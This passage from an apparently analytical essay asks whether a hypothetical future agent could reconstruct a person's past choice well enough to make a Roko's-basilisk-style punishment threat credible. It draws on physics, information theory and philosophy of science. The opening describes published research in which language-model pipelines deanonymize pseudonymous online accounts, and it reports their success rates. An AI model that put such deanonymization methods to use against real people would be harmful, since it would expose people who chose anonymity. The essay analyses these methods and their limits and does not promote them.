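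In Lermen and colleagues' system, a language model summarizes what each person has revealed about herself, and a search program picks the 100 accounts whose summaries are most similar to the LinkedIn profile. A second model chooses one of these or none, and a third checks the choice and gives the match a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which they adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

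The system matched about 445 people to the right account and four or five to the wrong one. Everyone in the test had an account to find, so the test didn't measure how often the system would assign an account to someone who had none.

Another experiment did measure this kind of false alarm. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, with a gap of a year between them, and tried to match the two sets among 10,000 candidates. Their full system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. They then added 5,000 users who had no match and counted how often a simpler version of the system named someone anyway. If π is the proportion of users who have a match, then

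precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F),

where T is the proportion of matchable users whom the system matches correctly, M is the proportion it matches wrongly, and F is the proportion of unmatchable users for whom it makes any guess.

From this they estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find at least 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers correct. This estimate calls for caution because the formula gives 90% only if F is no more than about one in a million. With 5,000 unmatchable users, a single false alarm would make F one in 5,000, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which the system made none. But even if the true rate were one in 5,000, the system would be quite likely to make no false alarms among 5,000 people, and at that rate only about 4% of its answers would be correct.

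People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community, the system identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its answers correct. Alice would be much harder to identify from one anonymous comment than from years of them.

Lermen and colleagues say that their success rates may be too high because most of the people in these experiments were not really hiding. Someone who links her forum account to her LinkedIn profile probably takes less care than someone who wants to stay anonymous. The researchers also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. An AI agent with web access appeared to identify nine of them and to get two wrong, but the researchers had to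 judge the matches themselves because there was no answer key.

Language models can also infer facts that people never state. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their writing. Income is one of the facts Bob would need for Roko's condition. Lermen and colleagues also report that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. As with Newcomb's predictor, however, we can't get t − f from an accuracy figure. Even the best models also struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions in a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues.

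A later agent would presumably have better models than those of early 2026. It could infer more from the same text, up to the limit set by the total variation distance, but it could not identify Alice from comments that no longer exist.

### Copies of copies

A record that lasts for centuries usually lasts because people keep copying it. Suppose Alice's record is a single yes or no, and each copying has a 1% chance of flipping it. If Bob punishes her whenever he finds a "no", then after one copying t is 0.99, f is 0.01 and t − f is 0.98. Each further copying multiplies t − f by 0.98, so after n copyings it is 0.98ⁿ. After 100 copyings, it is about 0.13. After 114 it drops below the 0.1 that the threat needs at q = 0.01, and after 228 it is less than 0.01.

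This is an example of a general result that Sober and Steel call the Markov Chain Convergence Theorem. The information that the latest copy carries about the original falls exponentially towards zero if each copy depends only on the one before it, the chances of each error stay the same, and an entry can change in either direction or remain as it was. The theorem applies to genes and gossip as well as ledgers, provided they meet these conditions. A real archive may not. An error rate of 1% might be realistic for a tired clerk, but computers that check their copies make far fewer errors, and digital records are in more danger from deletion than from copying mistakes.

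Sober and Steel also describe cases in which the information never disappears. In one of their models, each member of a fixed-size population has one of two traits. At each step, one individual dies and another, chosen at random, leaves an exact copy of itself. Without mutations, everyone eventually has the same trait, which is more likely to be the one that was more common at the start.

The same model can describe archives. Suppose 95 of 100 archives record Alice's choice correctly and five record it incorrectly. Occasionally one burns down, and its owners replace it with an exact copy of another, chosen at random. Eventually all 100 agree, with a 95% chance of being right. If these odds are the same whether Alice helped or refused, t − f settles at 0.9 and stays there.

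The other way to preserve information is to have many traces instead of one. Suppose that Alice's donation left 20 traces, each with only a 10% chance of surviving until Bob looks for it. If they survive independently, the chance that all 20 are lost is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 0.12, so Bob has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If any one trace would prove that she donated, and refusers leave no such traces, t − f is about 0.88. A helper who expected Bob to look might deliberately leave more traces.

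This result depends largely on the traces surviving independently. If all 20 are on the same company's servers and would be lost together, they are no better than one trace, and t − f is 0.1. In an intermediate case, there might be a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys everything, and otherwise a 20% chance for each trace to survive independently. Each trace still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one survives is about 49%.

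Weak traces can also add up. If each of three traces is twice as likely after a refusal as after a donation, and they are independent once we know which she did, then all three together are eight times as likely after a refusal. That is strong evidence by the standard Sober and Steel cite.

Copying can degrade old traces, but it can also create new ones. Sober and Steel point out that an ancient ancestor can be easier to learn about than a more recent one if it has more living descendants, since each carries some evidence of it. Evans and colleagues showed in 2000 how much branching is needed to preserve a yes-or-no answer. If each copying has a 1% error rate, some information about the original lasts forever as long as each copy produces more than 1/0.98², or about 1.04, further copies on average and the line doesn't die out. A single chain of copies with the same error rate loses Alice's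 answer after a couple of hundred steps.

Where the copies come from also matters. For a yes-or-no record with the same total copying error along each line, Bob learns more from four copies that descend separately from the original than from four that descend from two intermediate copies. In the second case, one early mistake is passed on to two of the four.

### Abundant traces and vanished ones

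Philosophers of science have argued about whether past events generally leave enough traces for us to infer them. Cleland argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that most local events leave far more traces than anyone needs. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, debris, solidified magma and a crater, and a geologist could infer the eruption from any of a huge number of small samples of this material. Geologists are therefore confident that a massive eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, although nobody can say when Vesuvius will next erupt. Cleland attributes this abundance of traces to the second law of thermodynamics and to the way waves of all kinds spread outwards from their source.

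Another of her examples is closer to Bob's problem. The paleontologist Mary Schweitzer and her colleagues found a layer inside the leg bone of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* that resembled the calcium-rich layer female birds develop when they are laying eggs. They concluded that the animal was female without needing to know how it had lived or died. Bob could likewise establish that a payment went through while knowing almost nothing else about Alice.

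In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), the philosopher Derek Turner objected to an earlier version of Cleland's argument. He argued that even if past events leave abundant traces, scientists may not be able to tell which of two rival accounts is true. Erosion, decay and heat destroy traces, possibly including the ones that would have settled the question. Examples like Yellowstone also involve a selection effect, since nobody can cite an eruption that left no trace.

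Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how detailed the question is. Cleland herself notes that as marks on old bones wear down, it gets harder to tell whether an animal's teeth or a person's tools made them. For a while, then, people can still see a mark but can't tell what made it. Similarly, evidence that Alice gave money could easily outlast any evidence of why she gave it.

It is risky, though, to declare a particular fact lost for good, because traces of it may survive that nobody yet knows how to read. Turner's best-known example of a lost fact was the color of dinosaurs. This was reasonable in 2005, since everything then known about fossilization suggested that pigments do not survive. Five years later, paleontologists found the tiny structures that had once held pigment in the fossil feathers of a small dinosaur, *Sinosauropteryx*. From their shapes, they worked out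 that it had dark stripes on its tail.

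## Can a lost record be recovered by reasoning back from the present?

The stripes of *Sinosauropteryx* had left structures in the rock that paleontologists only needed to learn to interpret. Suppose instead that the only record of Alice's choice was a page in her diary, and that she burned it. The ash contains no legible words, so Bob would have to work backwards from the ash, the smoke and the air to the page. Physicists call this retrodiction, which means inferring a past state from present evidence and the laws of change.

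There is a good argument that a future agent could, in principle, recover a lost record. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of motion are reversible, so two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present. If a page that reads "I gave" and a page that reads "I refused" burn under otherwise identical conditions, the molecules end up in different arrangements. Anyone who knew the exact arrangement could run the equations backwards and find out which page had burned.

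### The burned page

In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that no technology we know of, or could seriously envision, would recover a secret from a burned sheet of paper. He compares the task to unscrambling an egg. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid it, because entropy can fall in one region if it rises enough elsewhere. But it would take "a staggering level of control over the region's degrees of freedom", meaning all the ways in which its particles can move. Because the laws of physics are reversible, he can't rule out that some civilization of the very far future could do it, or could even recover thoughts that a person had never written down.

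RationalWiki objected that nobody could reconstruct the lost data "without reversing entropy", but Bob only needs to know what was on the paper, and doesn't need to restore it from the ash. A reader named Douglas Knight made this point in the comments on Aaronson's post and suggested that someone could measure the remains and simulate the fire. Aaronson agreed, but replied that having detectors accurate enough for this would, in practice, amount to having complete control over the region.

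The difficulty is therefore measurement. A five-gram sheet of paper contains roughly 4 × 10²³ atoms. Within a few years after it burns, its smoke has spread through the atmosphere, and every collision has passed some of the information to other molecules. Bob would have to measure all of them and know what state they were in before the smoke arrived. The reversibility of physical laws means that fire does not destroy the information, but Bob cannot recover it without these measurements.

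### How entropy can rise while information survives

One of Aaronson's readers asked how the entropy of the universe can keep increasing if information can never be destroyed. Aaronson answered with the example of his young daughter, who was emptying boxes around the living room and ripping or hiding her parents' notebooks. This increased the room's entropy, but the contents of the notebooks were all still there, only harder to find. Burning the notebooks would be a more extreme version of the same thing.

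In thermodynamics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see. Far more arrangements of molecules look like grey ash and a warm room than like a page with a particular sentence on it. Entropy rises when the page burns because what the observer can see now fits many more arrangements, although the molecules are still in just one of them.

One group contains all the microscopic states the world could have been in if Alice refused, and another contains all those it could have been in if she helped. The laws of motion carry both groups forward without merging them, and each keeps its original volume in the space of possible states. But the groups stretch and fold until they run through each other in very fine threads. An observer with perfect measurements could still tell which group the world belongs to, but one with imprecise measurements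 can't, because every region he can distinguish contains threads of both.

Observational entropy is a physical quantity that depends on what an observer measures. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) explains that it can increase even while the entropy of the exact quantum state stays the same. *Observational entropy with general quantum priors* (Bai, Šafránek and colleagues, 2023) shows that it also measures how hard it is to infer a system's original state from the results of a measurement. On this reading, a rise in entropy means that a particular observer can infer less about the past, and an observer with better instruments would see a smaller rise.

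### Chaos and mixing

The baker's map, a toy system named for the way a baker stretches and folds dough, shows how a reversible process can put a fact out of reach. Its state is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit of the first number moves to the front of the second number, and the other digits shift along. No information is lost, since a reverse step would move the digit back.

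Suppose the first digit of the first number is 1 if Alice refused and 0 if she helped, and all the other digits are random. After one step, her digit is at the front of the second number. After 20 steps it is in twentieth place, so Bob can read it only if he measures the second number to about one part in a million. After 100 steps he needs a precision of about one part in 10³⁰. If his instruments can read only 20 digits, t − f is 1 through the twentieth step and 0 afterward.

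The same shifting of digits makes the map chaotic, meaning small errors grow until they swamp everything else. An error in the first number doubles with every step forwards, and an error in the second doubles with every step backwards. Bryant had this effect in mind when he used the weather to argue that nobody could calculate what people did in the past.

Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that chaos can be defined as mixing. In a mixing system, any group of starting states eventually spreads so evenly that knowing the system began in that group barely changes the probability of finding it in any region. Werndl concludes that all sufficiently distant past events are almost irrelevant for predicting any event at any level of precision.

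If Alice's refusal barely changes the probability that Bob will find x, then finding x barely changes the probability that she refused. R(x) and H(x), the probabilities of x after a refusal and after a donation, become nearly equal for every x that Bob can distinguish, so the greatest possible t − f approaches zero.

But this applies only to systems that mix, and only after they have mixed for long enough, given the precision in question. Air mixes quickly, while ink in a closed book can stay in place for centuries.

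### When nearly all the evidence is worth nearly nothing

Bob might be able to observe much of the present, but not all of it. One of Aaronson's readers asked how much could escape an observer before the past became unrecoverable. Aaronson supposes that the observer doesn't know N bits about the past, each a yes-or-no fact. Chaotic mixing scrambles these bits together, and the observer then learns M bits about them from the present. Aaronson thinks recovery depends simply on whether M is almost as large as N. Each new bit halves the number of possible pasts, but the observer learns almost nothing about any particular fact until only a few possible pasts are left.

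We can see why by treating each observation as a parity check, which shows only whether an odd or even number of facts in some random group are true. Suppose there are three unknown facts: whether Alice refused, whether her neighbor owned a dog and whether it rained. Bob first learns that an odd number of the three are true. He can't infer anything about Alice from this alone. If he then learns that the dog and the rain are either both true or both false, he can conclude that she refused, although he still doesn't know about the dog or the rain. But if his second check had covered Alice and the dog, he would have learned whether it rained and still not known whether she refused.

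With N facts, there are 2ᴺ − 1 groups that a check could cover, and only one of them consists of Alice's choice alone. Bob can combine his checks, as he did with the first two. If none of them is redundant, M checks give him the parity of 2ᴹ − 1 different groups. The probability that Alice's choice alone is one of these groups is

(2ᴹ − 1) / (2ᴺ − 1) ≈ 2^−(N − M).

The same formula follows from a more general result. *Probability of Partially Decoding Network-Coded Messages* (Claridge and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016) uses that result to calculate how much of a message a receiver can decode from an incomplete set of packets, each of which combines parts of the message.

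If the checks determine Alice's choice, t − f is 1. If they don't, and the unknown facts were all as likely to be true as false, then both answers remain equally likely and t − f is 0. On average, t − f is therefore about 2^−(N − M). With the same stakes as before, the threat works only if q, the probability that Bob exists and punishes, is high enough:

| Bits Bob is missing (N − M) | t − f | q must exceed |
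|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1, which is impossible |

These figures don't depend on how large N is. If there are a million unknown bits and Bob learns 999,990 of them, he has 99.999% of the information and still can't make this threat work. If the same million bits were in an ordinary, unscrambled archive, losing ten at random would leave t − f at 0.99999. A heavier penalty can compensate for a few more missing bits, but each missing bit doubles the penalty he needs, and 100 would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

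### Knowing everything else

The threshold can also help Bob, because N counts only what he doesn't already know. *Black holes as mirrors* (Hayden and Preskill, 2007) describes another Alice, who wants to destroy her diary, and another Bob, a forensic scientist who can reconstruct burned pages from their ashes and smoke. She throws the diary into a black hole. Hayden and Preskill first treat the black hole as a string of ordinary bits, which they admit is highly unrealistic. The diary adds k bits to the string. Bob already knows all the other bits and the rule by which the black hole scrambles the string. The black hole then releases the scrambled string one bit at a time.

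If the diary has k bits and Bob has seen k + c bits of the string, any particular wrong version of the diary matches them by chance with probability 2^−(k + c). There are fewer than 2ᵏ wrong versions, so the probability that any of them matches is at most 2⁻ᶜ. If he sees ten bits more than the length of the diary, he can read all of it with a probability of error below 0.001. For a diary of 1,000 bits and a string of a million, he needs about 0.1% of the string.

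So an observer can miss nearly everything and succeed, or see nearly everything and fail, depending on what he knew beforehand. In the case of the burned page, Bob is badly placed. He would need to know the state of the surrounding air before the fire, and of everything the smoke later touched. That puts N at 10²³ or more, and he could afford to miss only a handful of bits. (For quantum information the threshold is different again: Aaronson says an observer generally needs at least half of everything that took part in the mixing.)

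Even an observer with enough information might not be able to use it. Hayden and Preskill imagine an observer looking up what he has seen in a codebook with an entry for every possible diary. For a 1,000-bit diary, the codebook would need about 10³⁰¹ entries. Some kinds of scrambling are much easier to undo. For example, a computer can solve a million parity checks with ordinary algebra. Knight suggested that a very patient civilization could try every possible past and compare the results with the present. Aaronson replied that if the observer knows only part of the present, chaos will often prevent him from recovering the facts he cares about, however much computing power he has.

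All of these calculations assume that Alice's choice survives only in scrambled form. If a bank's ledger still records her donation, Bob can read it there and doesn't need to reconstruct it from the smoke. The assumption may fail even for a burned page. Document examiners can sometimes read charred paper that has not crumbled, because the ink and the paper leave different residues. Another of Aaronson's readers observed that the larger the thing someone wants to hide, the more microscopic copies of the information there are, and the less likely it is that all of them will be lost. Whether Alice refused is a large fact in this sense, because it changed where her money went and what it paid for. A passing thought she had about the argument and never mentioned is more likely to survive only in scrambled form.

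The mixing also has to be thorough. Aaronson notes that if it isn't, the observer may have an easier calculation. Partial mixing may also leave a weak correlation between Alice's choice and something Bob can see, and that can be enough for a threat.

### Which systems keep information about their past

How fast evidence of the past fades depends on the system. Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, measure this with a quantity they call retrodiction entropy. They start with the probability of each possible initial state before anyone looks at the system. They then observe its final state, ω, and use Bayes' theorem to work out the probability P(α | ω) that it started in state α. The retrodiction entropy is

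S = −Σ P(α | ω) log P(α | ω),

where the sum runs over all the possible initial states. If there were eight equally likely starting points and the observation narrows them down to two equally likely ones, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1. If the observation is no help, it stays at 3.

Rupprecht and Vural prove that, on average,

retrodiction entropy = S_T − (S_t − S₀).

Here S_T is the uncertainty about the system's final state if we know its initial state, S₀ is the uncertainty about its initial state before we observe the system, and S_t is the uncertainty about its final state if we don't know the initial state. In equilibrium, S_t equals S₀, so we lose the ability to infer the past exactly as fast as we lose the ability to predict the future. If the system is spreading out from a confined initial state, S_t is greater than S₀ and the past is easier to infer than the future is to predict.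 If it is contracting, the future is easier to predict.

In a closed space, the system usually settles into the same pattern wherever it started, and the retrodiction entropy rises back to S₀. Vural compares this to a sugar cube in water, according to a University of Notre Dame summary. Someone who knows the cube's shape can predict how the sugar will spread, but can't work out the shape from the sweetened water.

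Rupprecht and Vural also calculated what happens to particles that start together and are randomly jostled. In a bowl-shaped energy landscape, which keeps pulling the particles towards the center, evidence of their starting point disappears completely. It also disappears on a flat landscape, but so slowly that in one example the entropy was still 2.5% away from its final value after 1,000 units of time. On a hill-shaped landscape, some of the evidence lasts forever. The slope drives the particles away from the top and magnifies any difference in where they started. It also magnifies the early jostling, but later jostling is too small to erase the remaining evidence.

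Some human choices may have effects that grow, as on the hill, rather than fade, as in the bowl. Alice's donation could have growing effects if it kept a small charity open in its first year. But if it went into a large fund that would have reached its target anyway, other donors might have replaced her money within weeks had she not given, and only the paperwork would show that she gave.

The effect of chaos is less simple than Bryant's argument suggests. Rupprecht and Vural studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is a constant. They divided the range into 500 small bins and asked how well someone who knew the final bin could guess the first one. When r is low, every starting number ends up at the same value, so the final value is useless as evidence even though the map isn't chaotic. As r increases, the numbers begin to alternate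 between two values, then four, then eight, and each doubling makes the final value more informative about the start. Retrodiction is easiest where chaos begins, at an r of about 3.57. Beyond this, it gets harder again, with a few exceptions, and by about 3.68 the numbers are thoroughly mixed.

Once a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, its position no longer shows where it started. Evidence of the past is lost here as surely as in a chaotic system, so knowing whether a system is chaotic is not enough to tell how much of its past can be recovered.

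High retrodiction entropy also doesn't always make a target safe. Suppose Alice was equally likely to help or refuse, and Bob's evidence gives him t = 0.55 and f = 0.45. The evidence reduces his uncertainty about her choice only from 1 bit to about 0.993 bits. But t − f is 0.1, which is the point at which the threat starts to work if q is 0.01.

### An attempt to retrodict chaotic systems

Rupprecht and Vural sought probabilities, while Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, tried to recover the exact starting number. Their example uses the logistic map with r = 4. If the starting number is 0.35, the next three are 0.91, 0.3276 and 0.88111296. Someone who sees only the last of these can work backwards, but each number has two possible predecessors, so there are eight possible starting numbers after three steps and usually 2ⁿ after n steps.

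Six of the eight candidates in this example are long, messy decimals such as 0.05667... and 0.97697.... The other two are 0.35 and 0.65. Dingle and colleagues' first method uses this difference to rank the candidates from simplest to most complex, measuring simplicity by how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink each number's digits. If the true starting number was simple, it will stand out more as the number of complicated candidates grows.

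The method was tested on four maps for up to 15 steps each, which gives as many as 32,768 candidates. The tent map doubles a number and subtracts the result from 2 if it is greater than 1, the Bernoulli map doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, and the Julia map squares a complex number and adds a constant. The starting numbers for the logistic, tent and Bernoulli maps had one or two decimal places. The average rank of the true number soon stopped rising while the list of candidates kept growing. In the Julia map, the true number came first in nearly all of 256 tests. When the starting numbers had four to ten decimal places, in tests on the Bernoulli map, the method needed more steps before it was any help.

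The second method looks for candidates that are far from their nearest neighbors. It worked well on average for the Julia map after more than five steps, although it failed for some starting points. It helped only a little with the logistic map, mostly when the true number was near 0.5, where there are few other candidates. It didn't help with the tent and Bernoulli maps, whose candidates are spread evenly.

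These successes depend on conditions Bob is unlikely to have. The first method requires the exact final number. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't plausible in real physics, where measurements contain errors and random disturbances can defeat the method. The method also has to list every candidate, and the number of candidates doubles at each step. If the starting number is an arbitrary real number with endless random digits, no candidate is simpler than the rest.

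The method also depends heavily on the assumption of simplicity. The Bernoulli map is the baker's map without its second number, so each step erases the leading digit instead of moving it somewhere else. The method can recover the missing digits only because a short decimal has so few digits. Only 99 numbers between 0 and 1 have at most two decimal places, which is less than 7 bits of uncertainty, so Bob could run all 99 forwards and see which fit.

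Bob still couldn't tell 0.35 from 0.65, because both lead to 0.91 and the same values follow. If 0.35 stood for refusing and 0.65 for helping, t − f would be 0. Preferring simpler histories can reduce the number Bob has to consider, but it doesn't help him when a history in which Alice refused is as simple as one in which she helped.

### A limit on what any device can know

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proves that no device inside a universe can infallibly answer every question about it, which may seem to settle the matter in Alice's favor. A device here is anything that someone can set up to address a question and that then gives a yes-or-no answer, such as an instrument, a computer that makes predictions, or an archive. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds however powerful the device is.

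The proof resembles the liar's paradox. Someone asks the device whether its answer to this very question will be no. If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Aaronson says it had always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it, but that spelling out such an idea formally is often useful.

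The question Bob cannot answer correctly is therefore about his own answer. Whether Alice made a donation in 2010 is a different kind of question. Although every device fails on some question, Wolpert also proves that for any single question with more than one possible answer, some device can answer it correctly. Alice would therefore need a reason other than the theorem to think that Bob could not learn her choice.

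The second result does not guarantee Bob success either. Proving that one of Wolpert's devices exists mathematically does not show that anybody could build it or that the evidence it needs will survive. His theorem also concerns devices that are certain to be right, but Bob can often make a threat work even if he is wrong nearly half the time.

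## Does some information about the past move out of reach for good?

To reconstruct a burned page, Bob would need to measure the light and heat from the fire as well as the ash and smoke. The ash and smoke stay on Earth, but much of the light and heat soon escapes into space. One of Aaronson's readers raised this problem in the comments on his post, recalling a talk about whether anyone can destroy information.

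The speaker was the physicist Charles Bennett. *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past* (Bennett 2009) compares how much information the Earth sheds with how much it can keep. Each square meter of the surface gives off about 300 watts of heat radiation at about 300 kelvins (27°C). Dividing the power by the temperature gives 1 joule per kelvin of entropy every second, which is about 10²³ bits, or more than 10³⁰ bits a year.

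The most durable store of information on Earth is rock, where a pattern of misplaced atoms can last for geological ages. Bennett assumes that the crust is 10 kilometers thick, holds one bit per cubic nanometer and renews itself every 100 million years. He concludes that it can store about 10²² new bits per square meter per year, although his assumptions give a figure closer to 10²³. At either rate, at least ten million bits leave Earth for every bit that rock could store.

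A complete microscopic record of the past therefore can't stay on Earth. But this conclusion comes from counting bits, so we can't tell from it which facts are lost. Bennett also calculates that a video of the Earth's surface, sharp to a millimeter and a millisecond, would need only about 10¹⁶ bits per square meter per year. That is about a millionth of what rock could hold, so the Earth has ample room for a list of who donated to what. Bob can find such a list only if something recorded the donations before the evidence left Earth.

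### Why Bob can't catch up with the light

An event's future light cone contains all the places and times that a signal from the event could reach without traveling faster than light. Light from Alice's choice travels along the edge of this cone, while Bob, on Earth a century later, is inside it. By then, any light that went straight into space is 100 light-years away. A radio signal he sent after it would stay 100 light-years behind, and a ship traveling at 99% of the speed of light would fall another light-year behind every century.

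Bennett thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably prevents a ship from ever overtaking light that has already left. Otherwise, a fast enough ship might eventually catch up, because interstellar space isn't quite empty and light travels slightly slower there than in a perfect vacuum.

Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy. If its density stays the same, we are surrounded by a cosmological event horizon, and nothing that happens beyond it can ever affect us, because the space between grows too fast for a signal to cross. Light leaving the Earth today should cross this horizon in roughly 11 billion years. Until then, something in its path could still reflect it back to us. After that, the loss is permanent, but even an agent that arrives within a few centuries will be too late to catch up with the light.

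### The light from one person

Alice's own body gives off an enormous number of photons, or particles of light. Skin and cloth emit about σT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is their temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If the outer surface of her skin and clothes has an area of 1.8 square meters and an average temperature of 300 kelvins, she emits

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ × 1.8 ≈ 830 watts.

The average photon carries about 2.7kT of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This comes to 2.7 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ≈ 1.12 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so she emits

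830 / (1.12 × 10⁻²⁰) ≈ 7 × 10²² photons per second.

Nearly all of them are infrared. She doesn't cool down quickly, because walls at 20°C radiate about 750 watts back at her.

Indoors, walls and furniture absorb most of these photons within about ten nanoseconds. The photons' energy becomes tiny vibrations that mix with the heat already there. Over the following hours, the heat reaches the outside of the building, which emits new photons. Some of these go straight into space, and the air absorbs and re-emits others. Being indoors therefore delays the escape but also scrambles whatever information the original photons carried.

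The infrared light from Alice and her room may not have carried much information. Bennett gives the example of a pottery kiln in which everything is equally hot. The pots and the walls glow alike, so an observer needs light from outside to see the pots. Alice is warmer than her room, so an infrared camera could show where she was sitting, but it could hardly show what she was deciding.

### Light that comes back

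Some of the light that leaves the Earth could return. Bennett uses the term "extraterrestrial fossils" for views of the Earth or old television broadcasts that reflect off something in space, by accident or by design. A mirror 50 light-years away would return light that left in 2010 in 2110.

But it would show almost nothing of Alice. A person in full sunlight reflects perhaps 4 × 10²⁰ visible photons per second. At 50 light-years, these have spread over a sphere of about 3 × 10³⁶ square meters, so a mirror of one square kilometer would catch about one every two centuries.

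A detector that was already running when Alice made her choice would be more useful. A security camera or a satellite turns some of the escaping light into a physical record that people can keep and copy. A distant probe could also record the light as it passed and radio the results home. But Bob can't install any of these after Alice has chosen.

Aaronson suggests that a far-future civilization could surround the Earth or the solar system with perfectly reflecting mirrors. The mirrors would have to be in place before the light left, and nobody has built them. Bennett adds that reconstructing any particular fact from fully mixed heat radiation would require reflecting so much of it back that the Earth would badly overheat.

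### Quantum limits on what remains

Quantum mechanics also limits what Bob can learn from the evidence he can reach. According to the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum evolution is linear, it must turn the superposition into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two separate copies of the superposition would instead be

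(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩,

which is a different state unless α or β is 0.

So nobody could have kept a copy of the exact quantum state of Alice's brain. But the machine in this example can copy a 0 or a 1. Whether Alice donated is the same kind of yes-or-no fact, so the theorem allows it to be copied in ledgers and photographs.

Another limit applies when mixing has spread a quantum state evenly over many qubits. Suppose that any 40 out of 100 qubits were enough to recover the state. Two people with 40 different qubits each could then both recover it, which would clone it, and quantum mechanics forbids cloning. Recovery must therefore require more than half of the qubits. Hayden and Preskill calculate that slightly more than half is enough. If a young black hole holds n qubits, including k that Alice threw in, someone who collects its radiation can recover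 Alice's qubits once about (n + k)/2 qubits have come out.

With less than half of the qubits, an observer learns almost nothing, even about a yes-or-no question. To see how this can happen, suppose two qubits are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 if Alice helped and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 if she refused. If Bob has only one of them, any measurement he makes gives the same probabilities in both cases, so t − f is 0. If he has both, he can tell the two states apart perfectly, and t − f is 1.

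This limit is much stricter than the one for ordinary bits. In Hayden and Preskill's classical model, Bob could read Alice's diary from a tiny part of the scrambled string if he knew everything else. In the quantum version, he can know the exact starting state of everything else and still learn almost nothing from 49% of the qubits. The reason is entanglement, which allows a whole system to have a definite state when its parts do not. Bennett notes that a quantum system can become random just because part of it escapes. He argues that if a laser of equal power replaced the sun, the Earth's heat radiation would look about as disordered as it does now, even though the incoming light would have no entropy.

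The half-way threshold applies only if Bob has nothing already entangled with the mixed qubits. If he has been collecting the radiation of a black hole that is more than half evaporated, that radiation is entangled with them, and he needs only slightly more than k new qubits to recover Alice's. Hayden and Preskill also assume that he knows exactly how the black hole mixes its contents and has unlimited control over the radiation. They don't know whether he could decode it in a reasonable time.

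Fast recovery also depends on the kind of mixing. *Free fermionic black holes as polarised mirrors* (2026) replaces Hayden and Preskill's random mixing with the behavior of particles that don't interact with one another, and finds that this prevents fast recovery.

On Earth, entanglement probably hinders Bob. Bennett asks whether newly formed rock might automatically preserve a scrambled summary of everything happening on the surface, but thinks it probably doesn't, because the rock would hold only a small share of the mixed system. He also considers the vibrations inside the Earth. These are probably no use either without what they are entangled with, most of which has already escaped. That is so even though they hold about a million times as much entropy as the planet radiates in a year, which might suggest that evidence that sank into them would last for half a million years.

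Bob can still reason backwards from whatever evidence he has. Barnett, Jeffers and Pegg (2021), in *Quantum retrodiction*, derive the method from ordinary quantum mechanics and Bayes' theorem. If an earlier event prepared state i with prior probability pᵢ, and a later measurement gives the result m, then

P(i | m) = pᵢP(m | i) / Σⱼ pⱼP(m | j).

For example, suppose a particle's spin points up if Alice helped and sideways if she refused, and she was equally likely to do either. Bob measures whether the spin is up or down, and a sideways spin gives each result half the time. If he finds it down, she certainly refused, but if he finds it up, the chance that she refused is one in three. Punishing her only if the spin is down gives t = 0.5 and f = 0. The best possible measurement would raise t − f to about 0.71, but none can raise it to 1, because the two states overlap.

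Surace and Scandi found in *State retrieval beyond Bayes' retrodiction* that Bayes' theorem isn't always the best way to retrieve a whole state after an irreversible process. But Bob doesn't need the whole state to decide whether Alice probably refused.

### A hundred million copies of a speck of dust

The half-way threshold applies to information that survives only in mixed form. Large-scale facts are easier to recover because the environment copies them many times. *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (Riedel and Zurek, 2010) calculates how many copies sunlight makes of a dust speck's position.

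Riedel and Zurek modeled the speck as a tiny sphere that could be in either of two places, lit from one direction. Each photon that bounces off carries a little information about where the sphere is. They worked out how much of the light an observer needs to be almost certain of its position, and counted each portion of that size as one copy. They found that one microsecond of sunlight makes about 100 million copies of the position of a grain one micrometer across.

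The number of copies grows in proportion to time, so a full second would produce about 10¹⁴. Requiring each copy to contain 99% of the information instead of 90% reduces the number only by about half. But if the light came equally from every direction, there would be no copies, as in the kiln. Riedel and Zurek consider this case very unnatural, since light from the sun or a lamp is uneven.

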